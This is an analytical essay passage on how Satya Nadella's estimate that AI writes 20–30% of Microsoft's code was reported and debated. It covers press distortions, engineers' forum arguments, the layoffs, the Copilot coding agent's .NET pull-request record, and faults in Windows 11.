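Nadella gave two possible values, "maybe 20, 30%", for a number he didn't know, and most reporters kept the higher one. SiliconANGLE wrote "as much as 30% of all of the code", Crouse also wrote "as much as 30%", and The Express Tribune (2025) wrote "up to 30%" of the code across the company's software projects. These phrases are hard to fault because they stay true however small the real share is, but readers will mostly remember the 30%. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, joked that to marketing people even 0.5% "qualifies as up to 30%".

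Some outlets changed which code the figure covered. TweakTown's *Microsoft CEO*, which listed PCWorld among its sources, reported that AI wrote 30% of Microsoft's new code. Nadella had not said "new", but this claim is more plausible than the one he made. TweakTown also printed a third version of the disputed phrase, "and in some of our projects", which includes both competing words, "and" and "in".

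Other outlets changed the number. Techzine's headline used the accept rate of 30–40%, but its opening paragraph gave the share of AI-written code as 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code* first gave the share as 20–30% and later as one-third. Its headline also said that AI may have written all the code of some projects, a claim that depends on Nadella having said "and" rather than "in".

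The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* came closest to Nadella's statement because it included the word "some". It also described Microsoft's method and the amount of code involved as unclear. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates 'fantastic' Python code* kept "maybe" in its headline and called the figure "fuzzy at best" because it might include autocomplete. However, it applied Kevin Scott's forecast that AI would write 95% of all code only to Microsoft's code.

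Zuckerberg's prediction changed more in press reports. Business Today's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reported that he had "dropped a bombshell" by saying AI would write 50% of Meta's code within a year. heise's *Meta-CEO Zuckerberg*, translated from German, reported that he put the current share at around 50%, which turned his prediction into an estimate of the present. According to Mauran's headline for Mashable, AI would do half of Meta's coding "by 2026", although a year from LlamaCon would end in late April 2026. In the article, Mauran did ask whether Zuckerberg meant Llama or the whole company.

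Engadget was the most openly sceptical about Zuckerberg. Earlier in 2025, he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Engadget argued that his interview with Patel pushed the date back to mid-2026 at the earliest, and that such predictions were at best advertisements for technology that did not yet exist. The complaint about the date is reasonable, but the later forecast was also for a considerably more capable AI, one that writes most of the code for a project and does it better than a very good engineer.

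GeekWire, PC Gamer and heise noted that neither man discussed jobs. On this point, GeekWire also cited a report from the previous week in which Microsoft predicted that every worker would become an "agent boss" in charge of a fleet of AI agents.

### What engineers argued

Engineers discussed Nadella's figure at length on Hacker News, in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Says Up To 30% of the Company's Code Was Written* (2025), and in *Now I understand why at each windows 11 update*, a thread on the forum network Lemmy. Most wrote under pseudonyms, and people annoyed by a claim are more likely to comment on it. The threads are useful for finding arguments, but they are a poor guide to how many engineers held each view.

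On Hacker News, the user wongarsu pointed out that Nadella had said "software", not "AI". Microsoft has long used rule-based code generators, which involve no language model, to produce code such as the interfaces that let one Office program embed content from another. Wongarsu thought it perfectly plausible that these generators had written 30% of the code. The site's moderator then replaced "AI" with "software" in the thread's title.

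This reading makes Nadella's sentence literally true of existing code, but it requires him to have changed the subject without saying so. Zuckerberg had asked about AI, and Nadella had spent the previous minute talking about AI tools.

More people suspected that the figure consisted mainly of autocomplete and boilerplate, the repetitive code that takes little thought to write. A Hacker News commenter who works in C#, one of Microsoft's main languages, said that much of the code in a C# project only passes values to the few functions that do the real work. AI tools are good at completing that kind of code, the commenter said, so their share could be high. On Lemmy, the user megopie bet that Microsoft was counting everything engineers wrote with an AI plugin installed, in which case the figure would measure AI-assisted code.

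UncleMeat, a commenter on Hacker News, argued that autocomplete amplifies an engineer's abilities, however much code it produces, whereas an AI that builds a whole feature from a product manager's request replaces the engineer. The percentage of AI-written code could be the same in both cases.

Some engineers replied that boilerplate is well worth handing over to AI. On Slashdot, jddj described having Claude write routine code, such as code to open a serial port on any of three platforms, and getting to the interesting work much sooner. Another commenter answered that copying such code by hand was more reliable, and that AI had produced database queries referring to tables that didn't exist.

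A similar argument on Lemmy ended in partial agreement. Taladar maintained that checking AI's code is slower than writing it, because the engineer has to understand the code as well as read it. Then mbtrhcs, who writes Java libraries and generally strongly opposes language models, described using one to fill in many near-identical methods. Taladar conceded that AI could be useful in a language as wordy as Java.

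Other engineers objected to counting code at all. In *No, mine's bigger. AI Code completion*, jsr6720 wished businesses had learned from their earlier attempts to measure output in lines, and compared using the accept rate to judging work by the speed of the printer. On Hacker News, fvdessen described rewriting a 40,000-line application in 2,000 lines to show colleagues a better approach, but they kept to the old one and used AI to write even more code faster. Measured by lines, the rewrite would count for one-twentieth as much as the original, though it was probably the more valuable work.

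In the same thread, faragon took Nadella's figure to mean that the same engineers were getting more done. Someone replied that engineers can produce a lot of code with "zero or negative real productivity". Faragon agreed, but said that this also happens without AI. Because it does, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity, whether it is used to praise AI or to criticize it.

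Many commenters attributed the figure to salesmanship. Microsoft sells Copilot, and Meta had launched a service for building on Llama the same day. On Hacker News, Techpineapple asked why Microsoft would not publish its method, since being open about how well AI wrote code should help sales. Another user, rsynnott, replied that it would help only "if it's effective at writing code", and added that companies that refuse to define a metric usually have something disappointing to hide.

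One Lemmy commenter said a manager had asked the commenter's brother to use more AI autocomplete so that the company could boast to investors about its share of AI-written code. The commenter also said that people at their own company, where profit shares depended partly on using the in-house chatbot, typed "Hello there" to it every morning. These accounts are hearsay about other companies, but they show how easily such a figure could rise without AI doing more useful work.

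PsychoSlashDot, a commenter on Slashdot, disputed the theory that the claim was a sales pitch, arguing that it was bad marketing for everything Microsoft sells except Copilot because customers want reliable software and don't trust AI to write it. Nadella had also volunteered that the tools had been weak at C++, which would be odd in a sales pitch. Microsoft's interest in selling Copilot is a good reason to ask how the number was calculated, but it doesn't show that the number was wrong.

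A minority found the figure believable because it matched their own work. ZipNada, on Slashdot, used language models to write code every day, usually found the results entirely adequate, and thought 20–30% "entirely possible". Tambo, by contrast, had found AI's code unusable because it raised errors and failed its tests, even though it looked right. Another commenter suggested that much of the disagreement came from how people asked, since asking for a single function with stated inputs and outputs works far better than asking for a whole program.

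In *Is 30% of Microsoft's Code Really AI-Generated?*, Diallo reported using both Copilot and Cursor, another AI coding tool, but couldn't honestly claim a 30% share, because adapting each AI-written function took enough work to make it Diallo's own. After watching the video, Diallo was struck by how many "maybes" were missing from the headlines. Diallo's main question was how Microsoft could tell which code was AI-generated. Senior engineers treat AI's suggestions as rough drafts, and once they have reworked one, nothing in the code shows where it came from. A tool could record what it suggested, but someone would still have to decide how much rewriting makes a line count as human-written.

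The argument about quality and security depended least on whether the figure was right. Techzine found it hard to understand Zuckerberg's view that AI would make code more secure. AI models sometimes invent the name of a software package (ready-made code that a program downloads). An attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name and wait for an engineer to accept the suggestion. Techzine cited research in which commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they used and open models 21.7%.

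On Tom's Hardware's forum, readers compared AI-written code to Bulldozer, an AMD processor whose flaws they blamed on automated design. One worried that if companies gave junior engineers' work to AI, they would later have nobody to replace the senior engineers who check it. Defenders of AI, such as jddj on Slashdot, argued that people had made all the catastrophic programming errors until very recently.

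### Layoffs

On 13 May 2025, two weeks after LlamaCon, Microsoft began laying off about 6,000 people, nearly 3% of its workforce. O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years*, reported that the company gave no specific reason beyond organisational changes, though it said the cuts would focus on managers. O'Brien ended the article with Nadella's estimate of AI-written code and correctly limited it to some projects.

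*Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise* (Ford and Day, 2025) provided the strongest evidence for a connection between AI and the layoffs. Software engineers held more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 jobs that Microsoft cut in Washington state. But Ford and Day did not say what share of Microsoft's Washington staff were engineers. If that was also about 40%, engineers were no more likely than anyone else to lose their jobs. Ford and Day did make this comparison for managers, who made up about 17% of both the people cut and the whole company. This casts doubt on Microsoft's claim that it was removing layers of management.

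*Microsoft plans to lay off nearly 2,000 employees in Washington state* (Nickelsburg, 2025) reported that Microsoft did not respond when reporters asked whether AI had played a role in the layoffs. The next sentence began with "But" and gave the 30% figure for AI-written code, this time for the whole company. In June, when Microsoft cut another 305 jobs, 67 of them in software engineering, GeekWire wrote that the data showed engineers were not immune to generative AI, but acknowledged that Microsoft had not said whether AI played a direct part.

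None of these reports showed that AI had taken over the work of the people who left. Some of them may well have lost their jobs because of Microsoft's spending on AI, whatever share of the code AI wrote. The company was spending $80 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure while promising to control costs.

### The agent's pull requests

Later in May, programmers found public pull requests in which Microsoft's new Copilot coding agent was struggling to fix problems in .NET, the company's platform for building software. In one, an engineer had to tell the agent that its new tests weren't running because it hadn't added the test file to the project, and then had to tell it that the tests were failing. Commenters compared the agent to a junior developer who doesn't read instructions, and felt sorry for the engineers.

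The failures were real, but they have little bearing on Nadella's estimate. He had described agent-written code as nascent, and Microsoft's staff had been using this agent for only about three months.

Microsoft kept using the agent on the same code, which it calls the "beating heart of .NET". According to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535. That is 61%, but the stated success rate is 67.9%, presumably because it leaves out about 90 requests that were still open. Giving the agent proper instructions raised its success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so poor preparation probably caused some of the failures people mocked in May. The agent did best at removing and tidying code (84.7%) and worst at making code run faster (54.5%).

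Tests made up 65.7% of the lines it added. If AI wrote 30% of a company's new code in those proportions, non-test code written by AI would make up only about 10% of the company's new code. Tests are useful, but the team warned that AI can write tests that treat a program's mistakes as correct behaviour.

### Faults in Windows

A Slashdot commenter joked within minutes of the thread opening that AI-written code "would certainly explain Windows 11." TweakTown made the same connection in its headline, and PC Gamer suggested that AI might explain some oddities in recent updates. Neither outlet offered evidence. The Lemmy user MeaanBeaan objected that Microsoft's software was terrible long before AI.

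The accusation became more serious after Windows 11 users reported failures in the Start menu, taskbar and File Explorer from July 2025, which Microsoft acknowledged in late November. PPC Land's *Microsoft bets on AI to rewrite Windows* blamed AI's code in its headline, but the article said only that the timing "raises questions". Neowin's *I hate that Microsoft might be vibecoding Windows but its inevitable* conceded that bugs alone prove nothing and pointed to the business background, including Microsoft's layoffs of thousands of engineers who knew Windows well. Losing those engineers could also have made Windows less reliable even if AI had written none of it.

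In March 2026, Microsoft promised to improve the quality of Windows, and in July it published a progress report, *Windows quality* (2026). Helm (2026) lists several planned improvements, including a faster File Explorer, lower resource use, more reliable drivers and better test builds. Engineers would need to make these repairs whether people or AI had written the faulty code. To determine whether AI-written code caused the faults, Microsoft would have to trace each fault to the change that introduced it and know whether AI wrote that change. Critics outside the company don't have those records.
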